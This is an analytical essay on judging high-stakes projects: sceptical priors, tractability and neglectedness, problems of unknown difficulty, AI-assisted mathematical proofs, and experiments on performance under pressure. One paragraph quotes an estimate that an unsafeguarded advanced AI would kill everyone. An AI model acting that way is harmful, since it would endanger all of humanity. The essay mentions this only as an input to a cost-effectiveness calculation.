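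Because these estimates are in powers of ten, the adjusted value of 0.6 is a median, and the average is higher because the best possibilities are so much better than the rest. This can change which project looks better. The rough estimate of 6 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1. The second project therefore has the higher median, at ten times a typical action against four. But the first averages about 43 times a typical action and the second about 38, so someone who maximises expected value should narrowly prefer the first. Karnofsky told Kaas that he had redone his analysis with the correct averages and the picture hadn't changed much. In this example the ranking does change, but the estimate of a million times a typical action still shrinks to about 43.

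### The exchange over existential risk

Kaas argues that only an extreme prior could make the best existential risk charities a bad investment. He considers Anna Salamon's estimate that research on the risk from AI would save eight lives per dollar on average. The best aid charities at the time saved a life for roughly $1,000. If Salamon's figure is either right or completely worthless, about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is right would be enough to make the research competitive, even ignoring future generations.

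But Kaas's other example shows how much depends on the quality of the estimate. He assumes a one-in-a-million chance per century of extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers ruled out such an impact in the near future for about $100 million, or roughly $10,000 per living person saved on average. That estimate draws on a geological record, and it is about ten times worse than aid, counting only people alive today. By contrast, the estimate that looks thousands of times better than aid depends on guesses about a technology that didn't yet exist.

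In the comments, Karnofsky said he had never thought his adjustment ruled out all existential risk charities, only those whose sole argument is the size of the stakes. He added that his prior concerns how much better one action is than another, so if one looks too much better, someone may, for example, have overestimated its chance of success or overlooked the indirect benefits of saving a life now. He also said he would pay $100 for a 1 in *N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is, provided the calculation was well supported.

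Kaas also warns against applying the adjustment twice. If the person who made the estimate has already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, the reader shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. Karnofsky agreed that this would be a mistake and said he hadn't recommended it.

### Which number needs shrinking?

Most estimates of impact multiply a chance of success by a value for the stakes, and either number can be uncertain. In the asteroid example, a census gives the city's population to within a few per cent, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the engineers' 60% estimate of the chance of success. Suppose similar missions have succeeded 30% of the time, and this record deserves the same weight as the engineers' estimate. The adjusted chance is then 45%, and the expected number of lives saved falls from 6 million to 4.5 million.

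The adjusted chance for the desert mission is also 45%. Suppose someone instead shrinks the estimate of 6 million lives towards what an ordinary charity achieves, and gets 6,000. Since the city still has ten million people, this implies a 0.06% chance of success, and nothing about the rocket supports that number.

When the stakes include future generations, the size of the stakes is often the least certain number in the estimate. William MacAskill's two figures for how many people will ever live, 10^16 and 10^24, differ by a factor of a hundred million. A sceptic may well want to lower the larger figure. Doing so weakens the case for a project but doesn't make the project less likely to succeed.

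In other cases the stakes are clear and the chance of success is mostly guesswork. In the comments on Kaas's post, Yudkowsky went through someone else's calculation of the value of work on AI safety. It gave an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that such an AI would kill everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people build the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they succeed. The product is about 8%. A critic objected that the last number could be right only if humanity survives with this particular organisation's work and dies without it, which he thought very unlikely. If that number were 0.03% instead of 30%, the product would fall to about 0.008%.

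Amodei made a similar point about biological weapons in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. He thought that if people understood the future danger well enough to counter it, doing so would obviously be worthwhile, even without a detailed calculation. But he doubted whether anyone could do much about it yet.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to adjusting the probability and then multiplying as usual, because this treats two actions with the same expected value alike, even if the reasoning behind one is much shakier and people should therefore be more hesitant about it. This is a good objection if the adjustment leaves something out, such as a harmful side effect nobody has considered. But if the adjusted probability already reflects all the doubts about the reasoning, hesitating again counts those doubts twice.

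### Why high-stakes projects can fail more often

Even with perfect estimates, funded high-stakes projects will tend to fail more often than funded low-stakes ones. Suppose a funder supports any project with an expected value of at least 10. A project worth 20 if it succeeds then needs a 50% chance of success, but a project worth 1,000 needs only 1%.

Suppose she receives 100 proposals worth 20 each and 100 worth 1,000 each. In both groups, ten proposals have a 60% chance of success and ninety have a 2% chance, so the stakes don't affect the chance of success. She funds only the ten good low-stakes proposals, and about six succeed. She funds all 100 high-stakes proposals, and about eight succeed. Her high-stakes projects fail 92% of the time and her low-stakes projects 40% of the time, purely because she accepted worse odds when more was at stake. She was right to accept them, because the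 high-stakes projects produce an average of 78 each and the low-stakes ones only 12.

Karnofsky later called this kind of strategy *hits-based giving*. The funder accepts that most grants will fail and relies on a few very large successes to make up for them. This is consistent with his 2011 essay, which objects to poorly supported estimates, because a well-supported estimate can still give a low chance of success. His emphasis did change, however. According to a note in Kaas's post, Karnofsky told GiveWell's board in January 2013 about a possible second GiveWell that would consider opportunities with less evidence behind them and choose among them with "a heavy dose of personal judgment".

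That approach is vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. The funder will back a hopeless project worth 1,000 if she overestimates its chance of success by just one percentage point, whereas she would have to be wrong by fifty points to back a hopeless project worth 20. Her high-stakes grants will therefore probably include more hopeless projects, and this time the extra failures are a real loss.

A funder needs a long record to tell bad estimates from bad luck. Suppose she makes 100 grants, estimating that each has a 1% chance of success, and all of them fail. If her estimate is correct, this happens 37% of the time. If the true chance is only 0.1%, which is below her threshold, it happens 90% of the time. A hundred failures are therefore only about two and a half times as likely if her estimates are ten times too high as they are if her estimates are correct. Five hundred failures in a row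 would be about ninety times as likely, and she ought to change her methods, unless all the grants depended on a single assumption and failed together.

Karnofsky justified his sceptical prior partly by arguing that many past actions could have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, but few turned out that way. Kaas replied that if each attempt had only a 10% chance of success, a handful of failures is moderate evidence at most. Five such attempts would all fail 59% of the time. To make the record more informative, someone would have to list the attempts, including the forgotten ones, and the chance of success people gave each beforehand.

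## What evidence shows whether a problem is tractable?

A full list of past attempts, with the odds people gave each one at the time, would settle Karnofsky's dispute with Kaas, but few fields have kept one. Mathematics comes closest, because mathematicians write down their open questions and usually agree on when someone has answered one. For other problems, people mostly have to estimate tractability from a formula and whatever evidence they can find.

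### Three factors

The EA Forum's *Tractability*, an entry on a discussion site about effective ways of doing good, treats tractability as one of three factors, alongside importance and neglectedness. Each factor is a ratio, and the units cancel when one multiplies them:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

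Importance measures the stakes, tractability measures how much of the problem a given percentage increase in spending would solve, and neglectedness is high when people have spent little so far. Suppose a problem threatens 10 million lives, people have spent $100 million on it, and a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.1% of it. The increase costs $1 million and saves 10,000 lives, or one life per $100. If people had already spent $10 billion, the same 1% increase would cost $100 million, or $10,000 per life. Doubling the number of lives at risk halves the cost per life in both cases without changing tractability.

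Multiplying the average stakes by the average chance of success can mislead someone who is unsure of both. Suppose a sealed box is equally likely to hold a puzzle worth $1,000, which you have a 0.1% chance of solving, or a puzzle worth $1, which you have a 99% chance of solving. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance is about 50%, and multiplying these gives about $250. The box is actually worth about $1, because the large prize only comes with the hard puzzle. People who expect high-stakes problems to be intractable are in effect claiming that stakes and chances of success are related in the same way, and they need evidence from the problems themselves.

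### A hundredfold range

The same entry lists a 2022 argument by Thomas Kwa, which implies that problems differ much less in tractability than in stakes. Kwa assumes *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, and he takes 10% per doubling as typical. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such opportunities are rare. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, before people could expect to solve 10% of it. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that on most problems that have a solution, and gives the examples of starting a colony on Mars and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The tractability of most problems worth considering would then lie within a hundredfold range.

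If Kwa is right, low tractability can't cancel very large differences in stakes. If two problems are equally neglected and one has 10,000 times the stakes of the other, someone who prefers the smaller problem would need to show that the larger one is more than 10,000 times less tractable.

The upper end of the range is better supported than the lower end. Nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem, so the upper end follows from arithmetic if 10% is typical. The lower end rests on a guess about what a thousandfold increase in resources could do. A commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion, and he answered that he assumed only that tractability changes little as a problem receives more resources. But a problem where each doubling of resources solves only 0.01% would also satisfy that assumption, so the lower end still depends largely on the guess.

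Kwa sets aside problems like hauling away a pile of rubbish, where each load costs about the same until the rubbish is gone, so the useful figure is the share that each dollar removes. A commenter pointed out that even here, the yard has room for a limited number of lorries. Kwa also sets aside problems that have no solution and problems, such as teleportation, that nobody knows how to approach. Impossibility has to be nearly certain to matter much on this scale. A 30% chance that a problem has no solution lowers its expected tractability by 30%, and a hundredfold reduction requires 99% confidence that it has none.

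Another commenter gives the example of funding a COVID-19 vaccine at the start of the pandemic. Increasing the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody can distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The commenter thinks people should assume logarithmic returns only when they know nothing about how a problem works, and drop the assumption once they know more. This seems right, and it limits the argument to problems that people understand poorly.

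Neglect can also be a sign of low tractability. One commenter had looked for ways to help people adapt to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. Funding might eventually create such organisations, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic.

A further objection was based on a list of how long one student would need for different mathematical tasks. Squaring an 18-digit number by hand takes about 10 hours, a typical research question about 3,000 hours including the degree, and a question far ahead of its time more than 100,000. The range is ten-thousandfold, or about a hundredfold without the extremes. One reader replied that a student who has failed for 100 hours should usually give the next 100 hours more than a 1% chance of success, since there may be a trick. Another thought a lower figure reasonable for a student who had tried every method they knew and couldn't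 learn new ones. People in most large efforts can learn new methods, which supports the higher figure.

### Returns in whole fields

The evidence for logarithmic returns comes mostly from whole fields. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on setting research priorities at Oxford, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew by about the same amount each year while resources grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow a similar pattern, and *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also reports steady rather than accelerating growth.

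One can estimate tractability by comparing the growth in a field's resources with its progress. If resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and people gain six months of healthy life per decade, each doubling of resources adds about 14 months. This overstates the effect of research if some of the gain came from better food or housing. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic when a field is new and worse when it is nearly exhausted.

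Progress in a field can be smooth even if each problem yields nothing until someone solves it, because the field contains many problems of different difficulty. For a single problem of this kind, expected progress can be smooth only because we don't know how hard the problem is.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt modelled this situation in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that a problem of difficulty *D* stays entirely unsolved until people have put in *D* resources, and is then completely solved. The model is for questions that need answering only once, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor, and not for tasks whose cost people can estimate fairly well, such as giving every child a laptop. He suggests using it when no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than about 30% likely to contain *D*.

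The simplest version spreads *D* evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*, so that every tenfold range in between is equally likely. Then:

- Chance of success by the time people have spent *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)
- Chance that one more unit succeeds after *z* has failed ≈ 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

These formulas assume that a solution exists. If a solution might not exist, their results are multiplied by the probability that it does, which falls as attempts fail.

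Suppose there is a 30% chance that a problem has no solution and a 70% chance that solving it takes between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. If the 70% is spread evenly over the roughly 16.6 doublings in that range, the doubling from 10 to 20 researcher-years has about a 4.2% chance of success (70% ÷ 16.6).

Suppose 1,000 researcher-years of work have failed to solve the problem. That rules out the two lowest ranges, which held 28% of the original probability, and leaves 72%. Solvable cases make up 42 of those 72 points, so the chance that a solution exists falls from 70% to about 58%. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves the problem rises from 4.2% to about 6% (4.2/72).

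| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that a solution exists | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Average chance per added researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 4.2% | 1 in 240 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 5.9% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 32% | 9.6% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When one doubling fails, the next is more likely to succeed because fewer doublings remain before the ceiling. But the doublings also become much larger, so the average researcher's contribution falls steeply.

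As with the asteroid, the value of a solution does not directly affect this calculation. The stakes matter only through the effort people have already made, since they have often worked harder on important problems.

Cotton-Barratt also keeps the stakes separate when he estimates the value of fusion research. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent so far. The tractability term is 50% divided by ln(100), or about 0.11. Multiplying this by $1 trillion and dividing by $5 billion gives about $22 of benefit per extra dollar. If a 50% chance required 10,000 times the spending so far, the benefit would still be about $11 per extra dollar.

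The choice of ceiling also has a fairly small effect in the worked example. With a ceiling of 10,000 researcher-years instead of a million, the next doubling after 1,000 failed researcher-years has about a 13% chance of success. With a ceiling of a billion, the chance is about 3%. Raising the ceiling by a factor of 100,000 therefore lowers the chance by a factor of only about four. Cotton-Barratt thinks that guesses of this kind rarely change the result by more than about a factor of ten.

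A wrong estimate of a problem's minimum difficulty matters more. If the problem takes at least 100,000 researcher-years to solve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 has no chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt's example is sending people to other stars, which is necessarily hard and won't happen soon. So someone who doubts that a high-stakes problem is tractable should explain why it can't be easy, because the model already allows for the possibility that it is extremely hard.

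### How long conjectures stay open

The histories of mathematical conjectures provide a rough check on the model. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 were settled and 84 were still open. The data roughly fit a constant 1% chance per year that any given open conjecture is solved, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. Asya Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance per year. She used a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020.

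A constant yearly rate fits logarithmic returns if the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. Hisano and Sornette use world population growth, about 1.8% a year, as a proxy for growth in the number of mathematicians. Effort then doubles about every 39 years, and the two yearly rates imply that mathematicians settle between 20% and 32% of the open conjectures with each doubling. The number of mathematicians has probably grown faster than the population. If it grew by 4% a year, the share settled per doubling would be between 10% and 16%, which is close to Kwa's typical figure.

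The samples are poor, however. A question settled within a few years seldom becomes famous enough for a Wikipedia list, which makes the typical wait look too long. People may also forget old conjectures that were never settled, which makes the wait look too short. Waits also vary widely. Among the conjectures that Kang and colleagues list as proved since 1960, the Adams conjecture took 8 years and the Heawood conjecture took 78. Hisano and Sornette themselves doubt that a meaningful conclusion can be drawn from such sparse data, covering a period when the number of mathematicians changed so much.

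They nevertheless estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a central question in computer science, by 2024, but nobody did. The estimate seems to count from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, because a 1% chance each year gives 41% over 53 years. For someone who already knew in 2012 that four decades of work had failed, the same rate gives only an 11% chance over the remaining 12 years.

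### Old problems and new methods

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

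Kwa had guessed that a thousandfold increase in resources would give much better than a 10% chance of solving this problem. The proof fits his guess but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows how to convert the AI's work into researcher-years. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, which gives some idea of its scale.

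In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believed it until May 2026, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Because the conjecture was false, no attempt to prove it could have succeeded, so decades of failed attempts were weak evidence about how hard it would be to disprove.

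These successes don't show how often AI solves hard problems, because companies tend to announce successes and not failures. The few counts that include failures are more modest:

- In May 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each.
- In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, about half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen.
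- For Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 open ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Five AI models tried each problem with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

The last result probably understates what the models can do, because the test accepted only proofs written in Lean, and a model may find an argument it can't formalise on that budget. Even so, the models left most of the problems an expert picked as hard unsolved.

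A new method complicates the model of unknown difficulty because it changes what a unit of effort can do. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who said that an AI model had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. His failure was good evidence that more of the same work would fail, but it showed little about whether a different method would. The 58% in the worked example should therefore move back towards 70% when researchers get a tool unlike anything their predecessors had.

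### Which problems are still open

People solve the easier important problems first, so those that remain open after much work tend to be hard. In the worked example, the chance of a solution is 70% after 10 researcher-years of failed work and 32% after 100,000, and the two cases differ only in the amount of failed work.

Bloom's catalogue contains many neglected problems, and some turned out to be easy. Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the problems that AI solved as obscure, forgotten questions whose solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Others had already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, a student posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 Chinese competition.

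In October 2025 the catalogue listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that "open" roughly meant at least one professional mathematician had searched for a published solution and not found one. The label did not mean that people had tried hard to solve the problem, and a failed literature search is much weaker evidence of difficulty than a failed attempt at a proof.

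Success rates can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported results on 13 problems after screening 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs. For nine of the 13, the team had found existing solutions in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

A neglected problem can still be hard. Experts may have spent a month on it, seen no way forward and left without publishing anything, so the public record shows no failure. Inferring anything from neglect therefore requires finding out who has looked at the problem, for how long and why they stopped. Their stopping is good evidence that the problem is hard if they all got stuck at the same step, but weak evidence if they left because nobody would pay them.

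### Stronger and weaker signs

The best evidence that people can solve a problem is that someone has already solved it, or one very like it. In the worked example, after 1,000 failed researcher-years, learning for certain that a solution exists raises the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed from 6% to 10%. Learning how someone did it raises the chance much further. Even a slow, expensive method helps, because it limits how difficult the problem can be. The solved problem has to be similar, though. A spacecraft has pushed a small asteroid off course, which is better evidence that people can deflect other small asteroids than that they can deflect one a thousand times heavier.

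A proof of impossibility is equally conclusive evidence that a problem can't be solved, but only for the exact problem it covers. Physics rules out perpetual motion machines, for example, but not efficient engines. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but according to Liu, experts mostly care about two dimensions, where the question is still open. Impossibility results about AI also rule out solutions only to the exact problems they cover.

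Another kind of evidence is a plan of attack. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He said these weren't important problems, because nobody had a way to attack them. It is clearer to separate stakes from tractability and say that the stakes were enormous and the tractability was close to zero. A plan is good evidence of tractability if people have tested its riskiest step. The lack of a plan is weaker evidence of intractability, since nobody seems to have had a promising plan for the unit distance conjecture shortly before an AI model disproved it.

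Fast, accurate feedback is nearly as strong a sign that a problem is tractable. A mathematician can check a formal proof without waiting for events, and loses little by discarding a wrong one. Someone trying to prevent a nuclear war may wait decades without learning whether a policy helped. We can infer little about such problems from AI's recent success in mathematics, largely because of this difference. Inaccurate feedback can be worse than slow feedback because it leads people to build on mistakes. Two problems were removed from one set of open mathematical problems in July 2026 because their checking programs couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution.

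Partial progress is harder to interpret. If a task consists of 100 similar parts and a team has finished 40, the team can predict the rest fairly well. But Cotton-Barratt warns that in research, almost all the difficulty may be in a single sub-question, so a team could answer nine questions out of ten and still have most of the work left. Whether people have finished the part that stopped everyone before them matters more than how many parts they have finished. This also applies to dividing a large problem into smaller tasks.

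Expert opinion is the weakest of these signs when experts only judge whether a problem can be solved. Most mathematicians believed a false conjecture about unit distances, and Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent, then helped produce one within four years. Experts seem better at comparing problems than at judging whether one is hopeless. Bloom's selection of hard problems has held up fairly well so far, although one test on a small budget can't establish much. Experts also know unpublished details, such as which approaches their colleagues abandoned, so asking them where they got stuck is more useful than asking whether they think anyone can succeed.

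## Do high stakes change how well people and institutions perform?

How important a proof is doesn't change which step a mathematician is missing, but people who know how much depends on their work may think less clearly, work harder, or find it easier to raise money and recruit colleagues. Economists and psychologists have studied the effects on thinking and effort mostly by paying people unusually large sums for short tasks.

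### Large payments for short tasks

In *Large stakes and big mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) tested whether very large payments can make people perform worse. According to their 2005 working paper, they had 87 residents of a rural town in India each play six games, and randomly assigned each person a top payment of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. A "very good" score earned the full amount, a "good" score earned half, and anything lower earned nothing. People in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month on average, so someone in the 400-rupee group who scored "very good" in all six games would earn nearly five months' spending.

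The table gives average earnings as a share of the maximum.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting nine metal pieces into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Repeating a sequence of coloured lights | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Recalling the last three digits read aloud | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Steering a steel ball through a maze | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% |
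| Rolling a ball up two rods | 23% | 22% | 10% |
| All six games | 35% | 37% | 20% |

Raising the payment from 4 to 40 rupees made little difference to performance, but people offered 400 rupees earned a much smaller share of it. None of them fitted all nine pieces into the frame within two minutes, compared with 25% to 33% of those offered less.

Each group had only about 29 people, so the results for individual games are uncertain, and the fall in earnings was statistically clear in only three of the six. The payment thresholds make the decline in skill look larger than it was. In the digit game, the average score fell only from 4.9 to 4.6 between the lowest and highest payments, but the share of people who reached the top threshold of six fell from 43% to 21%. A small decline in skill could matter just as much outside the games, though, if a problem is one where partial progress doesn't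 help.

In another experiment, 24 students at MIT did two tasks for up to $30 each and again for up to $300 each. One task was to find two numbers in a grid that added up to 10, and the other was to press two keys alternately as fast as possible. With higher pay, the students did better at key-pressing but worse at adding. This fits the idea that money increases effort, and that more effort helps only when effort is all a task needs.

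The team also had 39 students in Chicago solve anagrams for 33 cents per anagram. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private but 0.67 in front of other students. People working on important problems often have an audience too, though an audience isn't the same as a large payment.

Psychologists call this kind of failure *choking under pressure*. One explanation goes back to 1908 experiments by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, in which mice learned to avoid electric shocks fastest when the shocks were moderate. On this view, performance improves as people become more alert but worsens when they become too agitated. They may be distracted by thoughts of the money, or start thinking about movements they normally make automatically.

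### Later experiments

Later results have been less alarming. In *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, Holst-Hansen, Bergenholtz and Schwieren (2020) publicly registered their plan, then gave 149 people anagrams and addition problems. They found that the size of the reward had no significant effect on performance or on how hard people said they had tried.

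Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, reused the MIT adding task with 293 students in Chile. The higher payment was again ten times the lower one, and a student could earn about $300 in four minutes, roughly half a month's tuition. Among students who enrolled without knowing the task, the average was 6.2 correct answers at the lower payment and 5.8 at the higher one, a difference small enough to be chance. Half of these students did worse at the higher payment and 40% did better. Some of this variation must be luck, because people rarely get the same score in two short rounds.

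Macera then let one group of students practise for up to 20 minutes, and the higher payment raised their average from 6.3 to 6.8. She recruited a separate group with a flyer asking "Are you fast at adding up numbers?", and their average rose from 7.4 to 8.3. The practice result is stronger evidence because that group was chosen at random, while the students who answered the flyer differed from the others in ability and perhaps in confidence.

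In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether large payments help people avoid well-known reasoning mistakes. Their subjects were 1,236 university students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn either 130 shillings or 13,000, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

In one question, students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for cancer has it. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer, so the chance is about 8% (8 out of 103). Most people give a much higher number because they overlook how rare the disease is. In the version that gave only percentages, about 11% of students got close to the right answer with normal pay and 8% with very high pay, a difference that could easily be chance.

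Across all the tasks, students spent about 40% longer on each question when the pay was very high, so they evidently cared about the money. Accuracy clearly improved only on questions where a tempting first answer is wrong but easy to check, rising from 38% to 48%. In the other five tasks, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had asked 68 economists and students to predict the results, and the average prediction was that performance would improve by about 25% when pay rose from normal to very high.

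Enke and colleagues also found that spending an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase in accuracy of only about one percentage point. They suggest that the students needed a better way of looking at the problem, which is hard to get just by trying harder. Unlike people who choke, these students didn't clearly do worse when the stakes were high.

### Evidence from sport

Free throws in professional basketball are a useful test of performance under pressure because the players have practised for years, face real consequences and shoot without interference. *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation* (Dietl, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reviews two studies of the NBA, the American professional league. One found that players were about one percentage point less likely to score in the last 30 seconds of a very close game. The other found a fall of 5 to 10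 percentage points in the final seconds of very close games, but none when the score was tied.

Results from other sports are mixed. Biathletes competing in their home country ski better but shoot worse, which resembles the difference between key-pressing and adding. Handball players take penalties best when the most is at stake. In football shoot-outs, players are less likely to score the decisive penalty if their team is behind and more likely if it is ahead.

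Dietl and colleagues analysed more than 7.5 million plays from 13 NBA seasons. The best-paid players did better in the final minutes of close games than at other times, while the worst-paid tended to do slightly worse. At least part of this pattern is a selection effect, because clubs pay more for players who can cope with pressure, so it doesn't show that a high salary protects people from pressure. Employers can select people in a similar way by giving the most stressful jobs to those who have handled similar ones well.

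### From four minutes to ten years

Research on a large problem differs from these tests in ways that mostly make choking less likely. A free throw is over in seconds, and the students in Chile had four minutes, but a researcher who has a bad day can usually repeat the work, and a colleague can check it. Research teams also select and train their members, and selection and training turned a small loss into a gain in Macera's experiment.

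The stakes also affect researchers less directly. In the experiments, a wrong answer cost people their own money within minutes, whereas someone developing a vaccine usually earns the same salary whether the disease threatens a thousand people or a hundred million. She may care a great deal about the difference, but she isn't reminded of it at every step of her work.

Experiments may understate how people react to extreme pressure. *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline* points out that laboratory payments rarely agitate people as much as, say, a piano competition. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people tried to succeed ten times in a row, and their heart rates climbed faster and faster as the streak grew. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* notes that most studies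 compare only two levels of pressure, which makes it hard to find the point where more pressure starts to do harm.

Years of strain may also do damage that a four-minute task cannot reveal, such as burning people out or leading them to hide a bad result from a ministry that is counting on a good one. The experiments justify some concern about single moments that nobody can repeat, such as a launch or a decision in an emergency, but they are weak evidence that a ten-year research programme will fail because the stakes are too high. The Nairobi result seems more relevant to such a programme than the Indian one. If the team lacks the right idea, its managers will probably gain more by hiring people who think differently than by reminding everyone how much is at stake.

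### Problems that seem too big

Stakes can also affect whether people start work at all. In *Small Wins* (1984), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that people often describe social problems as enormous to spur others to act, which makes action harder. A problem on that scale is too complicated to think through and leaves people anxious or helpless, so they fall back on old habits. He recommended *small wins*, which are concrete, completed results of moderate importance. Alcoholics Anonymous, for example, asks its members to stay sober one day at a time instead of for life. Gay rights campaigners persuaded the Library of Congress to stop cataloguing books on homosexuality under abnormal sexual relations, which was far easier than changing public opinion.

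Weick relied on examples, mostly of successes, and on the theory that too much arousal harms performance, for which the evidence is mixed. His advice to pursue small wins works best when each step is valuable by itself, as a day of sobriety is. An asteroid that engineers have pushed only a tenth of the necessary distance still hits the city. But a test on a harmless asteroid would be a small win, because the engineers would learn whether their method works.

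*Pseudoinefficacy*, by Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga (2015), describes a related reaction in which people felt less good about helping a child when they also learned about other children they couldn't help. The name refers to a false sense of being ineffective, since their help benefited the child just as much.

Those experiments mainly measured feelings, but an earlier one measured donations. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate from $5 they had just earned. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who also read statistics on hunger affecting millions gave $1.43. The statistics may have made donors feel powerless or distracted them from the girl. Either way, people gave less when shown the larger problem, though a dollar would have bought the same amount of food.

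A large problem could therefore be less likely to be solved because its size discourages people from contributing. That is a reason to describe the work differently and to show people what their own contribution can achieve. But this discouragement doesn't imply that the work of those who do contribute will be less effective.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020, by contrast, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January, and the American company Moderna injected its first volunteer with an experimental vaccine on 16 March. On 15 May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and manufacture vaccines. By the end of August it had committed more than $10 billion to six candidates, two from each of three types of vaccine, before anyone had results from a large trial.

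Some of this money paid for factories to start production during the trials, so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked. If it failed, the government would have to throw them away. The government instead promised Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, to be paid only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and Moderna followed a week later. American regulators authorised both vaccines in December, eleven months after the genome was published.

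The World Health Organization counted about 50 vaccine candidates in human trials that November and more than 150 at earlier stages. Many never reached the public, and others arrived late. Sanofi and GSK, which the US government supported, had to reformulate their joint vaccine because it produced too weak a response in older adults. With so many attempts under way, the failure of one mattered much less.

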